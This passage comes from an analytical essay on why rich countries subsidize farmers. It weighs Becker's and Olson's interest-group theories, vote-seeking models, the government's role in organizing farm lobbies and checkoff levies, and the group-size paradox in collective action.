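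The example also holds the subsidy per farmer constant, which a price support does not do. If 48 of the 50 farmers sell their land to the other 2, who grow the same amount at the same supported price, the transfer stays at 5,000. The other 98 people then pay 51 each instead of 2, and each remaining farmer receives 2,500. A price support is cheap when people spend little of their income on the product, however many farmers grow it. Hagedorn cites a similar argument made by Bates and Rogerson in 1980, that a group seeking allies to help raise its own price does best to choose those whose goods take up a small part of its spending. In rich countries both the number of farmers and the share of income spent on food have fallen, so it is easy to mistake an effect of the smaller food share for an effect of having fewer farmers.

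### Relative size and the number who must cooperate

In Becker's view, a group has an advantage when it is small relative to the number of people who pay for its support, whereas in Olson's the advantage comes from having few members who must cooperate. In the law article *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review?*, Elhauge (1991) points out that a lobby of a few corporations is small in Olson's sense even if the corporations have huge assets and thousands of shareholders, because each can act on a single decision by its leaders.

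Writers often combine Becker's explanation with Olson's. Becker (2006), in *On Agricultural Subsidies by Rich Countries*, mentions both in one sentence, but adds that farmers may not be easy to organize because they are spread over the countryside. Richard Posner, the judge who shared a blog with Becker, gave mostly Olson's explanation in 2008. He put American farm support at about $50 billion a year for a million farmers, and argued that farmers were so few that they could organize effectively. But a million people are few only in Becker's sense, because Olson's theory treats a group that large as latent, and support averaging $50,000 each does not by itself stop its members from free riding.

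### The unexplained influence function

Becker's influence function represents the combined effect of elections, parties, ministries and committees, but he did not derive its shape from how any of them work. Bullock had to choose a shape to get a numerical result. In the simulation, the first dollar that farmers spend moves the transfer by $2.50 in their favor, and the first dollar that taxpayers spend moves it by $1.70 in theirs. The farmers win because of these numbers. This did not matter for Bullock's study of elasticities, but the model does not determine which group wins until the function is specified. Gardner called the idea that spending determines influence "too simple," and described the general theories of Becker and Olson as still sketchy on the evidence.

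Gardner compared Becker's approach to the way economists explain what people buy without explaining their tastes. As long as tastes stay the same, economists can predict the effect of a higher price. Becker can likewise leave the influence function unexplained and ask what happens when deadweight cost rises or a group shrinks.

This defense works well for deadweight cost and less well for size, because relative numbers are part of the function. Farmers who decline from half of the population to a fiftieth also lose nearly all their votes. They benefit from shrinking only if taxpayers' weaker resistance outweighs the lost votes, which the general form of the model doesn't guarantee. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *Inefficient Redistribution*, make the opposite assumption, that farmers' power grows with their number over some range, which gives farmers a reason to prefer support that keeps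 people in farming. They present this as an extension of a remark in Becker's 1985 article that the influence function might depend on the method of support.

### Government as a machine

Bullock describes government in Becker's model as a kind of "machine" that turns pressure into policy and has no will of its own. Politicians in this model never support farmers out of conviction or in the hope of a quiet election.

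The best defense of Becker's theory is that the same pattern appears under very different political systems. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the United States all subsidize their farmers, while poor countries tax theirs under both democracies and dictatorships. If the details of institutions determined farm policy, we would expect more rich countries to be exceptions. Adding a government with its own aims does not necessarily overturn the theory either. Bullock also simulated a model by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman in which the government cares about everyone's welfare but gives extra weight to groups that lobby. In that model too, farmers received less in total when supply was more elastic.

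This argument explains the direction of farm policy well but the amount of support poorly. Becker's 2006 essay puts support at 68 percent of farm revenue in Switzerland, 64 percent in Norway, 56 percent in Japan, 16 percent in the United States and 5 percent in Australia. Farmers were a small part of the population in all five countries, so their relative size can't account for differences that large. Something else must explain them, perhaps institutions, imports or the kind of land a country has.

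In Hagedorn's account, farmers tend to be loyal to one party, so a party that wants more votes can usually win over other voters with smaller benefits. Farmers should therefore do badly when parties compete openly for votes. Hagedorn concluded that farmers and farm politicians have a common interest in keeping farm policy out of such contests and in the hands of associations, officials and specialists in parliament. If so, the low cost of supporting a small group helps farmers only because other voters give farm policy little attention, and a reform that put it at the center of elections could hurt farmers even if their numbers stayed the same.

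### Taxpayers who never organize

In Becker's equilibrium, taxpayers weigh their losses and spend accordingly, but real taxpayers may have no organization that could do this. According to Hillman and Ursprung, the economist Toke Aidt showed in 2003 that Becker's logic holds only if every group is organized and active. Taxpayers have an incentive to stay passive, and it is strongest when a policy has a high marginal deadweight cost. A wasteful policy could therefore win, contrary to Becker's conclusion.

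Becker could answer that passivity is a matter of degree. Taxpayers can vote against a government or support a party that promises lower taxes, which takes much less organization than lobbying, and a heavier tax gives them more reason to do so. His model already allows them to be bad at producing pressure. But including free riding in the model's cost function assumes that the group exists and can collect something from its members. Olson's latent groups may produce no pressure at all, and a small change in the tax would then not lead them to produce any.

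Ando, in *Do interest groups compete?*, tested Becker's assumption that groups respond to each other, using records of pressure over which species the United States should add to its endangered list. The groups did respond to costs and benefits, but the results did not support the hypothesis that pressure from one side changes how much the other side exerts. This suggests that Becker's claim that groups respond to their stakes is better supported than his claim that they respond to each other. The results are only weak evidence about farm lobbies, because they come from a different area of policy and from data that Ando describes as limited.

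### An observation that would separate Becker from Olson

Suppose two countries each have 100,000 farmers with equally good roads, schools and organizations, but one has half a million people and the other has 50 million. Olson's theory gives no reason to expect more farm support in the larger country, because the farmers face the same problem in organizing. Becker's theory does give a reason, because the same subsidy per farmer costs each non-farmer there about 1/125 as much. The same comparison could be made within one country over time, if its towns grew through immigration while the number of farmers stayed the same.

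Olson predicts that 20 growers of one crop will get more support than 20,000 growers of another with the same total sales. Becker's model also allows for this, because pressure is cheaper to produce with fewer members. Evidence that the number of members matters therefore supports Olson without refuting Becker. Evidence would count against Becker if it showed that support does not depend on the cost to each payer when the number of producers is held constant.

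The clearest test would compare a small group whose support is expensive for other people with a large group whose support is cheap. For example, a staple food might have 200 growers and price support that costs each household $200 a year, while a spice has 20,000 growers and support that costs each household $2. Olson would expect the staple growers to do better. Becker would expect them to face much stronger resistance, and if the spice growers did better, the low cost to others would be the likelier reason. Comparisons of support across crops come closest to this test, provided they record both how many people grow each crop and how much households spend on it.

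## The view that politicians support farmers without being lobbied

When Congress passed the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, the start of large-scale federal farm support, about a quarter of Americans lived on farms. That was far too many to organize easily, and the Farm Bureau had been losing members for years. But farm prices had collapsed, and politicians who wanted votes could see that without hearing it from lobbyists.

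De Gorter and Swinnen (1995), in *The Political Economy and Institutional Determinants of Public Policy in Agriculture*, argue that pressure-group theories explain the 1933 law badly, along with other facts, and that economists may have overstated the importance of lobbying. They prefer politician-voter models, which go back to the American economist Anthony Downs. In these models, politicians compete by offering policies, and citizens support them according to how much the policies help or hurt. Nobody has to organize, so free riding is not an obstacle. The 1933 law is hard to explain by better organization among farmers, because the Farm Bureau had weakened. But the Farm Bureau was still a lobby, so the law doesn't prove that lobbying was unimportant.

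### Votes from people who have fallen behind

In *Explaining price policy bias in agriculture*, de Gorter and Tsur (1991) modeled a society with a rural group, an urban group and politicians who want as much support as possible. An extra $1,000 matters more to someone with a low income than to someone with a high one. A politician can therefore gain support by taking money from the higher-earning group and giving it to the other.

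A simple example shows how far this might go. Suppose the support a person gives or withdraws equals the gain or loss from the policy, divided by the person's income after it. A farmer whose income rises from 64 to 80 gives 16/80, or 0.2 units of support. If there is no deadweight cost, the politician does best by choosing a subsidy that makes

farm income / other income after the policy = √(farm income / other income before it).

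If farmers earn 64 and everyone else earns 100 before the policy, the policy raises the ratio of farm income to other income from 0.64 to 0.8. The politician stops there because further transfers would lose more support among taxpayers than they would win among farmers. In the table, farmers always earn 64 before the policy.

| Farmers' share of population | Income of others before the policy | Subsidy per farmer | Tax on each other person |
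|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 10% | 100 | 14.7 | 1.6 |
| 2% | 100 | 15.7 | 0.3 |
| 2% | 144 | 31.6 | 0.6 |

Swinnen and de Gorter (1993), in *Why Small Groups and Low Income Sectors Obtain Subsidies*, found that when a group shrinks, supporting it costs other people less, and this outweighs the group's lost votes. The result holds under standard assumptions, mainly that each additional dollar buys less support than the one before. It matches Becker's result but requires neither lobbying nor deadweight cost. As in the earlier example based on Becker's model, most of the effect is gone by the time farmers are a tenth of the population.

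The theories differ on the last row of the table, where the subsidy doubles because other people have become richer, while the number of farmers and their own earnings are unchanged. Olson's theory does not explain this increase, because the farmers are no easier to organize.

Small size doesn't always help farmers in this kind of model. If they earned the same as everyone else, they would get no support, however few they were. If they earned more, they would be taxed, and the fewer they were, the more each would pay. De Gorter and Swinnen use this to explain why poor countries tax export crops more heavily than food crops that compete with imports. The exporters are often a few large, efficient farms, including plantations, while the food growers are many smallholders, so Olson's theory would predict the opposite. In de Gorter and Swinnen's view, the exporters pay more because they already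 earn more. A simpler explanation is that export taxes are easy to collect, which matters a lot to a poor government.

The income gap is much worse at explaining why poor countries tax farmers in general. De Gorter and Swinnen argue that the gap between farm and city grows as a country industrializes. But a small gap should lead to a small subsidy, not to a tax, unless farmers are better off than townspeople, which they usually aren't. Anderson and Tyers, in *Agricultural Protection Growth in Advanced and Newly Industrialized Countries*, say that cheap-food policies in poor countries widen the existing gap between city and countryside.

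The median income of American farm households is now higher than that of all households, so politicians who only wanted to close an income gap would have stopped supporting them. The theory can still fit this fact if voters look at income from farming alone, or at how farmers are doing compared with a few years ago, but neither claim is in the original model.

### Food as a small part of household spending

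Anderson and Tyers explain the change from taxing farmers to supporting them partly by the share of household spending that goes to farm products. In a poor country, farm products can make up more than half of a nonfarm household's spending. If policy raises their price by 20 percent, the household loses about a tenth of its purchasing power. When farm products make up 5 percent of spending, the household loses about 1 percent from the same policy.

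Employers in rich countries also have less reason to object to farm support. Where workers spend half their wages on food, higher food prices soon lead to demands for higher pay, so factory owners side with their workers against the farmers. In a rich country, food prices affect wages less, and wages are a smaller part of factory costs because machines do more of the work. Swinnen (1994), in *A Positive Theory of Agricultural Protection*, combined the food share, capital intensity, the income gap and the size of farming in a model of politicians seeking backing, and concluded that several causes together explain why farm support rises with development.

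Anderson and Tyers add that many city people are fond of farmers, often because their own parents or grandparents farmed. Food also fell in price relative to other goods for most of the twentieth century. Farm support could therefore slow this decline without making food more expensive than it had been, and few groups bothered to oppose it.

This account attributes farm support only partly to politicians acting unasked. Anderson and Tyers also give a large role to farm cooperatives and lower organizing costs, and they reject simple vote-counting because governments in poor countries tax farmers even though most voters there are farmers. The models of de Gorter and his coauthors partly meet this objection because they include how strongly people feel as well as how many they are. Masayoshi Honma, who commented on the paper at a conference, pointed out that its political costs and benefits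 are politicians' own estimates of the support they would win or lose, which researchers can't observe directly.

### Why a declining industry may lobby harder

Governments protect other declining sectors besides farming. Textiles, clothing, footwear, steel and shipbuilding have all had unusually high protection in the United States and Europe. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud (2007), in *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying*, explain this without assuming that politicians care about falling incomes. In their model, politicians respond to lobbying, and firms in declining industries have more to gain from it.

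Suppose setting up a firm costs 100, which can't be recovered. In a growing industry, new firms enter until each firm is worth 100. If the existing firms win a subsidy that raises this to 120, more firms enter until competition brings the value back to 100, so the firms that paid for the lobbying gain nothing. In a declining industry, a firm may be worth only 60. A subsidy that raises its value to 80 attracts no new firms, because entering would still cost 100, so the existing firms keep the whole gain.

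A dairy farmer who has paid for a milking parlor is in this position. The argument is less convincing for farming as a whole, because newcomers can't create more good land and much of what a subsidy adds to farm income ends up in the price or rent of land. Landowners could therefore keep much of the gain from a subsidy even when farming was doing well. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud conclude that industries protected from new entrants should lobby in good times as well as bad. If farming is such an industry, sunk costs don't explain why farm support should rise when prices fall.

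### Losses that count more than gains

Another explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing a sum of money more than one would enjoy gaining it. To test whether it affects opinions about tariffs, Freund and Özden, in *Trade Policy and Loss Aversion*, asked 303 visitors to the National Mall in Washington about an imaginary manufacturing industry in June 2004. Each person answered one of three questions. In all three, a product that everyone buys cost $40 with the tariff and $30 without it.

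When the tariff would prevent a $20 million loss and a 10 percent pay cut, 60 percent of people supported it. When it would raise profits by $20 million and pay by 10 percent, only 37 percent did. But when the tariff already existed and removing it would cause losses of that size, 61 percent wanted to keep it, so people were willing to keep a tariff that most would not have introduced for gains of the same size.

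This may help explain why well-off American farmers keep their subsidies, because a subsidy introduced in a slump becomes part of the income that people think farmers should have, and removing it later looks like taking something away. The survey is weak evidence for this because it asked tourists and other passers-by about a made-up industry. People may also feel less protective of large landowners than of factory workers facing a pay cut.

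Freund and Özden also built loss aversion into a model of trade policy. As the world price falls through a certain range, the government raises protection just enough to keep the domestic price constant, which they call compensating protection. If the world price keeps falling and the industry shrinks further, protection eventually declines. The model gives these results whether or not industries lobby. But loss aversion could also work through lobbying. In the model in a dissertation, *The Effects of Loss Aversion on Trade Policy*, industries decide whether to form a lobby and are more likely to form one after a loss.

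### A century of farm policy in Belgium

Swinnen (2009), in *Political Economy of Agricultural Distortions*, notes that support would be expected to rise as farmers become fewer, whether because they organize better or because supporting them costs other people less. Falls in farm prices are a more useful test because they can happen within a year or two, while the number of farmers, the roads and the farm organizations change little. Olson could explain why farmers wanted help in a slump, but not why free riding would be less of a problem then. Grossman and Helpman's lobbying model does not predict that support rises in bad times either.

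American farm support rose in bad times, according to work by Bullock that de Gorter and Swinnen cite. *Economic development, institutional change, and the political economy of agricultural protection* (Swinnen, Banerjee and de Gorter, 2001) provides the most detailed test, using annual data on 11 Belgian farm products from 1877 to 1990.

Belgian farm policy changed quickly between the wars. In the 1920s, a fairly good decade for farmers, policy reduced wheat growers' returns by 9.5 percent of the value of their output. In the 1930s it raised them by 21 percent. Support for butter rose from 4 percent to 31 percent. The farm population share fell only from 17 percent in 1930 to 14 percent in 1939, and de Gorter and Swinnen report that Belgian farmers were well organized long before the large subsidies began. A sudden improvement in organization is therefore unlikely to explain the change in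 policy.

Across the whole period, support was higher when the expected world price was lower, but the estimated effect is small. A 10 percent fall in the expected price raised the ratio of the Belgian price to the world price by about 1.4 percent, so policy offset only about a seventh of the fall, far short of the constant domestic price in Freund and Özden's model. The effect may not reflect new decisions by politicians, because a tariff set as a fixed sum per tonne automatically becomes a larger percentage of the price when the price drops. A fixed tariff worth about 16 percent of the world price would produce an effect of this size on its own. Swinnen and colleagues used prices forecast from earlier years to avoid a purely arithmetical link between price and support, but that does not remove the link a fixed tariff creates.

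The results for food spending are easier to interpret. Before 1968, products that took a larger share of household spending got less support. Belgium's history fits this pattern well. When cheap overseas grain halved the value of the country's wheat output in the late nineteenth century, the government still let wheat in freely. Food made up more than 60 percent of consumer spending, and industrial workers and factory owners both opposed more expensive bread. Farmers got few tariffs, and most of those were on animal products and oats. In 1935 a general strike against a proposed grain tariff brought down the government, and its successor paid grain growers a subsidy per hectare instead.

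After 1968, when Belgium joined the common farm policy of what is now the European Union, the effect of food spending disappeared. Consumers may have had less influence over decisions made at the European level. Or food may have become too cheap for them to care, since bread, beef, butter and sugar together made up less than 8 percent of spending by 1973.

Changes in voting rights can help separate the effect of votes from that of lobbying. Swinnen and colleagues found that farm support rose after Belgium gave all men an equal vote in 1919, which gave small farmers and farm workers more political weight. The wider but still unequal franchise of 1893 had no clear effect, probably because it also strengthened industrial workers, who wanted cheap food. Both results are what we would expect if politicians were responding to voters. But the estimate for 1919 compares whole periods, so it may include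 the effects of other changes that followed the First World War.

For a given share of household spending, products that made up more of the national economy got more support, which goes against the idea that small sectors are cheap to help. Swinnen and colleagues suggest that more capital was tied up in these products, so more people had something to lose.

### Declining groups with and without a lobby

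The Belgian study did not measure organization or lobbying. It also left out the share of people working in farming, partly because that share fell while voting rules and other institutions were changing. Farmers may have lobbied harder through the same organizations when prices fell, as Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud would expect. A direct test would compare groups whose incomes fell by similar amounts, some with a lobby and some without.

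Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud describe some evidence of this kind from outside farming. The real wages of unskilled American workers fell substantially in the 1980s, but only a small share of them got protection for their industries. Work by Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi suggests that those who did were well organized, such as clothing workers. Kishore Gawande and Usree Bandyopadhyay found that greater import competition went with more protection for organized American industries and less for unorganized ones. If politicians helped struggling industries unasked, the unorganized ones should have received more protection too.

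Swinnen's 2009 review points out that the same two studies also estimated that lobbying has very little weight in politicians' decisions. This is awkward for the lobbying view, because such a weak influence seems unlikely to determine which industries get help, unless being organized also matters in other ways. For example, organized workers may be easier for a politician to notice and more likely to vote together.

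## The view that governments built the farm lobby

In the United States, taxpayers covered much of the cost of organizing farmers. Federal and state governments hired the people who set up local farm associations, and those associations grew into the country's largest farm lobby. If farm lobbies usually begin this way, farmers do not have to overcome free riding by themselves, and their number may matter less to their political strength than what governments want from them.

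### An association in every county

Under the Smith-Lever Act of 1914, the federal government and the states shared the cost of county agents, who taught farmers methods developed by agricultural colleges and experiment stations. *The Farm Bureau*, a history of the organization, traces the system to demonstration farms that a federal agent named Knapp had used to spread better practices in Texas.

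Many state governments required a county's farmers to form an association, as evidence that they wanted the advice, before the county could get government money for an agent. These associations became known as Farm Bureaus. A handful already existed. The first, a branch of the chamber of commerce in Binghamton, New York, hired an adviser in 1911 with help from a railroad and the Department of Agriculture. Olson considered the early ones too few to matter, and they too existed to improve farming rather than to lobby.

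The condition made organizing far easier because a small number of interested farmers could bring an agent to their own county, whereas a campaign for higher wheat prices needed support across the country. Once hired, the agent often had to keep the association going or lose the job. Many counties therefore had a salaried organizer before there was a national lobby.

Government spending on the agents rose sharply during the First World War. The University of Maine Cooperative Extension's *History of Extension Associations* describes a nationwide network of county offices by the end of 1920. The county Farm Bureaus combined into state organizations, which formed the American Farm Bureau Federation in 1919. Two years later it had 466,000 members.

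### Why membership rose and fell

Members usually received the agent's technical publications and got the agent's help first, while other farmers got help last or not at all. Olson therefore saw the dues as an investment in farming advice, and probably a good one. The Farm Bureau also faced little threat from cheaper rivals, because private advisers could not easily undercut an agent paid from taxes.

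Other farm organizations and businesses objected once the Farm Bureau began to lobby and set up cooperatives, because public money was subsidizing a competitor. Under the True-Howard agreement of 1921, named after a federal extension official and the federation's president, agents were no longer supposed to organize Farm Bureaus, run membership drives, collect dues or manage the organization's publications. Farm Bureau membership dropped considerably the next year and kept falling, to 163,000 in 1933.

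A simple example shows why Olson blamed the agreement. Suppose an agent's advice is worth $30 a year to a member, and dues are $10. If nonmembers wait so long for a visit that they get only $5 worth of advice, joining gets a farmer $25 more in advice, well above the dues. If the agent then starts treating everyone almost alike, and nonmembers get $25 worth, joining adds only $5. The farmer is better off quitting, even though the advice is as good as ever and the federation is winning more in Congress.

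Farm prices had partly recovered by the middle of the decade, but membership kept falling. Olson's explanation fits this better than hardship alone, especially since the agents' help to the Farm Bureaus faded gradually rather than stopping in 1921. Comparing states where agents kept close ties to the Farm Bureau with states where they cut them would give stronger evidence than the national totals.

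### The New Deal and a second farm organization

The Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 required someone to tell farmers across the country how much they could plant, how much of their crop to plow under and how large their government checks would be. Only the extension service had experienced staff in every county, so the Roosevelt administration gave the work to the county agents. Because the agents now handled planting limits and payments as well as advice, it seemed prudent to join the Farm Bureau, the organization closest to them, and its membership began to recover. There were stories of agents mailing government checks and bills for Farm Bureau dues in the same envelope, though Olson thought such cases exceptional.

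This advantage did not last. The administration soon built its own system for running the programs, staffed by local committeemen whom farmers elected and the government paid for part-time work. By Harry Truman's presidency, the committeemen and their friends and neighbors had become an influential farm organization that often opposed the Farm Bureau.

The government had now helped to create two farm organizations that disagreed with each other. It could not easily undo the first, the Farm Bureau, when relations worsened in the later 1930s, partly because the Bureau was recruiting members through its insurance and supply businesses. A government that organizes farmers to carry out its policies may later have to bargain with them.

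### Levies that every producer must pay

A government can also overcome free riding by making everyone contribute. A checkoff is a compulsory levy on a farm product that pays for advertising and research. (The Farmers Union used the same word for dues deducted from cooperative dividends.) Congress authorized the first modern federal checkoff, for cotton, in 1966. *Nearly $1 Billion in Mandatory Fees on Agricultural Producers*, a critical report by the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, puts the total collected in fiscal 2025 at about $990 million, including $377 million from dairy and $42 million from beef.

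The U.S. Code's *Required terms in orders* sets the rules for beef. Whoever buys an animal deducts $1 from the payment to the seller, and up to 50 cents of that can go to a state program instead of the national one. A rancher who thinks the advertising is useless pays the same as everyone else. USDA (2026) cites studies that found returns of $13.41 for each dollar spent on the beef program and $5.93 for dairy. If those figures are even roughly right, producers who relied on voluntary contributions would probably have bought far too little advertising, as Olson's theory predicts. The returns are averages, so they don't show that every producer gains.

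The boards that manage the money may not use it to lobby, and Zwagerman (2016) describes this restriction as common to all the federal programs. The beef law makes one exception, for recommending changes to the program's own rules. But it also requires the promotion committee to hire established, industry-governed national organizations, which may lobby with their other money. The $39.5 million beef plan for fiscal 2027 funds eight national organizations (St. James, 2026, *Beef Checkoff Approves $39.5 Million 2027 Promotion Plan*).

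R-CALF USA, a ranchers' association that opposes this arrangement, argues that payments for overhead and staff time strengthen lobbying indirectly. For example, a group might collect $10 million in dues and spend $3 million of it on offices and staff. If checkoff contracts cover $1 million of those costs, the group can spend another $1 million of its dues on lobbying. The effect disappears if the contracts pay only for extra costs that the promotion work creates. R-CALF's argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much extra lobbying the checkoff has paid for.

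### The beef case and the government's control

Two livestock associations and several cattle producers challenged the beef checkoff because it made them pay for advertising they disagreed with. According to Middle Tennessee State University, they relied on a 2001 case in which the Supreme Court had struck down a similar program for mushrooms. In 2005 the Court ruled against them six to three. The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, treated beef advertising as the government's own speech, which people have no constitutional right to refuse to fund. The secretary of agriculture had the final say over every word and could remove any member of the committee that designed the campaigns.

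Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with the result for other reasons but was reluctant to call the advertisements government speech. She noted that the government's own dietary guidelines recommended limiting foods high in saturated fat.

R-CALF tried again in 2016, arguing that checkoff money was funding the private speech of state beef councils. It won an injunction, and the Department of Agriculture then made agreements with councils in 20 states. An appeals court ruled in 2021 that these agreements were sufficient, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Tubbs, *Challenge to Beef Checkoff Denied*).

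The legal defense of the checkoff is hard to reconcile with the political one. A bill that members of both parties reintroduced in 2025 would stop the larger checkoff boards from hiring groups that also try to influence policy. According to Beef Loving Texans' *Opportunities for Fairness in Farming (OFF) Act* (2025), the threshold is $20 million in annual revenue, and universities are exempt. In Kansas Livestock Association's *OFF Act Is An Attack On American Agriculture*, the head of the National Cattlemen's Beef Association objects that farmers and ranchers fund and direct the programs themselves. The Supreme Court, however, upheld the beef program because the government controlled the message.

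That control had practical effects in 2026. In June, three Wisconsin dairy farmers sued over checkoff spending on environmental and social projects. In September, Secretary of Agriculture Brooke Rollins told every federal checkoff to stop funding such work, and wrote that the administration was "aligning checkoff programs with its policy positions." The plaintiffs agreed to pause the suit (Kirwan 2026, *After Wisconsin Lawsuit, USDA Tightens Rules On Dairy Marketing Funds*). The administration agreed with the farmers and gave them what they wanted, but a later secretary could use the same authority to bring the projects back.

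North Dakota law let four named industry groups nominate six of the nine members of the state's beef commission. On October 23, 2026, a judge held this unconstitutional because the law named the groups without setting any qualifications that others could meet. The attorney for the ranchers who sued described the excluded producers as people unwilling to pay a trade group's dues (Fortozo, 2026, *Court finds ND beef board nomination process unlawful*). On that account, a say over checkoff money was a selective incentive to join, much as priority access to the county agent had been. The judge left the checkoff in place, and the commission was considering an appeal.

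Producers can vote a checkoff out, but for beef and soybeans a referendum normally requires a request from 10 percent of them. In 2019 only 708 soybean growers, or 0.13 percent, submitted valid petitions, according to the National Taxpayers Union. Most growers may be satisfied. But free riding also helps to keep a compulsory checkoff going, because ending it would be a collective good for the growers who dislike it, and each of them can leave the petitioning to others.

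Farmers sometimes vote against paying more. Western Livestock Journal's *MN ranchers reject Beef Checkoff price increase* (2026) reports that Minnesota producers voted down a refundable increase of 50 cents for the state program in May. A producer who valued the advertising but wanted others to pay for it could have voted yes and then asked for a refund, so the result suggests that many doubted the spending was worthwhile or resented having to request refunds.

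### The National Farmers' Union and British price reviews

Some European governments went further and made one farm union their regular partner in policy. Political scientists call this kind of arrangement corporatism. The organization gets a recognized role and in return helps the government reach and carry out decisions.

Britain's National Farmers' Union was founded in 1908 and was well established before it gained this position. During the Second World War, the government controlled much of what farmers grew and needed their cooperation to feed the country. The Agriculture Act of 1947 continued the partnership in peacetime. It guaranteed prices for the main farm products and required ministers to review them each year, after consulting bodies that appeared to represent producers. In England and Wales, ministers consulted the National Farmers' Union. The Farmers' Union of Wales, which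 broke away in 1955, did not receive official recognition until 1978.

The union gained a place in discussions of costs, incomes and prices before ministers decided. A 1957 law also gave farmers some protection against sudden cuts. The government could not lower the total value of the guarantees by more than 2.5 percent in a year, after allowing for changes in costs.

In exchange, the union lost some of its freedom to protest. It had to keep the talks confidential, and it could hardly campaign against prices it had just endorsed. Ministers still made the final decision, and in some years they set prices without the union's agreement. Farmers also accepted supervision of their work. Until 1958, the state could remove people from their land for farming it badly in serious cases.

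### France's FNSEA and the chambers of agriculture

A 1924 law created France's chambers of agriculture, one in each department. They are public bodies with elected members and income from a surcharge on the land tax. The main farm union, the FNSEA, was founded in 1946. Its candidates came to control most of the chambers, which put people from a voluntary union in charge of tax-funded offices and staff.

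From the 1960s, governments worked with the FNSEA and its allied young farmers' organization to modernize farming. Union representatives sat on bodies that influenced who could buy land and which farms received help to expand. The chambers employed advisers much like the American county agents. Farmers who wanted land or advice therefore had a reason to stay on good terms with the local union, whether or not they agreed with its position on milk prices.

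The FNSEA also had to share responsibility for a policy that encouraged older farmers to leave and small farms to close. Rival unions accused it of running farm policy together with the state it was supposed to bargain with. After 1981, a Socialist government ended the FNSEA's privileged status by recognizing some of these rivals. The FNSEA remained the largest union, although its joint lists with the young farmers received just under half of the farmers' vote in the 2025 chamber elections.

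### Did state help come before farmers' power?

The order of events in the United States is good evidence that government helped create the Farm Bureau. The Smith-Lever Act came five years before the national federation, and earlier mass farm organizations had mostly collapsed, so a strong national farm lobby probably did not force the law through. Farmers' votes may still have mattered, since about a third of Americans lived on farms. Businesses in farming towns, like the Binghamton chamber of commerce, also had their own reasons to want more productive customers.

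It is much harder to show that the Farm Bureau then brought about farm support. In 1933 it was weakened and had only about one member for every 40 farms. Its leaders worked closely with the new administration, but the large growth in membership came after the New Deal program began, and partly because of it.

In Britain, the union came first and gained its privileged role decades later. Although the union was already organized in 1921, the government abolished price guarantees for grain that year because falling world prices had made them expensive. This also counts against the view that politicians help farmers most when prices fall. The difference by the 1940s was that the government needed home-grown food, first during the war and then while it was short of dollars for imports. France had high farm tariffs in the 1890s, before either the chambers or the FNSEA existed, so neither body can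 explain the origin of French farm protection.

State help may matter more for keeping farm programs than for winning them. Writing in 1968 for Resources for the Future, an American research institute, Marion Clawson pointed out that farm programs had created a large bureaucracy, inside government and the farm organizations, that had a strong interest in keeping them. Farm areas and their small towns had just lost about a dozen seats in Congress, and Clawson expected further losses. But farm interests that could never have started a program might still be able to defend it. American farm payments have continued for more than half a century since those losses, which is consistent with this view, though businesses that profit from farm programs could also have defended them.

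Cases in which governments withdrew their help are better evidence of how much farm lobbies depended on it than whether the help or the lobby came first. The Farm Bureau lost nearly two-thirds of its members after 1921, when it had few other private benefits to offer. The FNSEA kept its lead after losing its special status in 1981, and the National Farmers' Union survived the end of the price reviews when Britain joined the European Community in 1973. By then both had long-established local branches and services, and the British union had close ties to an insurance company. An organization may need the state most in its early years, before it has other ways to keep its members.

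The theory does not explain why governments wanted strong farm organizations in some countries and not in others. The marketing boards that Krueger described also gave governments an administrative link to farmers, but many governments used that link to pay farmers less than their crops were worth. County agents worked for a government that wanted farmers to produce more and was willing to let them organize. A cocoa board funded by the difference between the export price and the price it paid growers had little reason to help them form a lobby.

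## Whether smaller groups lobby harder in theory

A larger group of farmers can spend more on lobbying than a smaller one even if each member contributes less. For example, a thousand farmers who pay $20 each can spend twice as much on a lobbyist as 50 farmers who pay $200 each. The argument for the group-size paradox, the claim that larger groups are less able to obtain what their members want, confuses a smaller contribution from each member with a smaller total. Without help from a government, two million farmers do seem likely to find free riding harder to overcome than twenty would, but this doesn't show that the larger group will contribute less in total.

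Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, report general agreement that people tend to give less in a larger group. Theorists disagree about the group's total contribution. In practice, people in larger groups may not always give less. In experiments described in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, laboratory groups of up to 100 people provided a collective good as well as small groups did, although one person's contribution made almost no difference.

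### Goods that sharing does not use up

In 1974, John Chamberlin and Martin McGuire separately argued that total contributions can rise with group size if sharing does not use up the good. A frost warning, for example, is as useful to each farmer when 10,000 people hear it as when 10 do.

Suppose a farmer would pay $500 a year for a frost warning service if nobody else paid, and would cut that amount by 50 cents for every dollar other farmers put in. Two such farmers would pay $333 each, or $667 together. Nine would pay $100 each, or $900 together, and 99 would pay $10 each, or $990 together. As the group grows, each farmer leaves more of the cost to others, but the total still rises toward a limit of $1,000.

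The result depends on each farmer cutting their own contribution by only 50 cents when others give an extra dollar. Chamberlin called a good "normal" if people cut their contribution by less than a dollar in this situation. If these farmers cut theirs by a full dollar, the total would stay at $500 however many there were, and if they cut it by more, the total would fall as the group grew.

Olson was still right that a larger group falls further short of the best amount. The service is worth far more in total to 99 farmers than to nine, but the 99 spend only $90 more on it.

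Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, were too harsh in concluding that Olson's argument does not stand up to close technical analysis, because sharing uses up much of what lobbies ask for. If the government sets aside $1 billion for dairy farmers, every additional farmer leaves less for the others. Olson's condition for one member to pay for everyone also concerns this kind of benefit if the total gain stays fixed.

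### Splitting a prize

Esteban and Ray's model covers both kinds of benefit. Several groups compete for a government decision, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, which can be money or time. Each member takes everyone else's effort as given and contributes until the burden of one more unit of effort would exceed the expected gain from it.

A simplified version shows how the main result comes about. Suppose *n* members would split a prize *V* equally, and each unit of effort raises their chance of winning by a fixed amount *q*. One more unit is then worth *q* × *V* / *n* to the member who supplies it. Let the marginal cost of effort, meaning the cost of one more unit, be *c* × *a*^*b*, where *a* is the amount the member already gives. The exponent *b* measures how quickly effort gets harder. If *b* is 0, every unit costs the same. If *b* is 1, a member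 who doubles the effort also doubles the cost of the next unit. Each member stops when

*c* × *a*^*b* = *q* × *V* / *n*, or *a* = (*qV* / *cn*)^(1/*b*).

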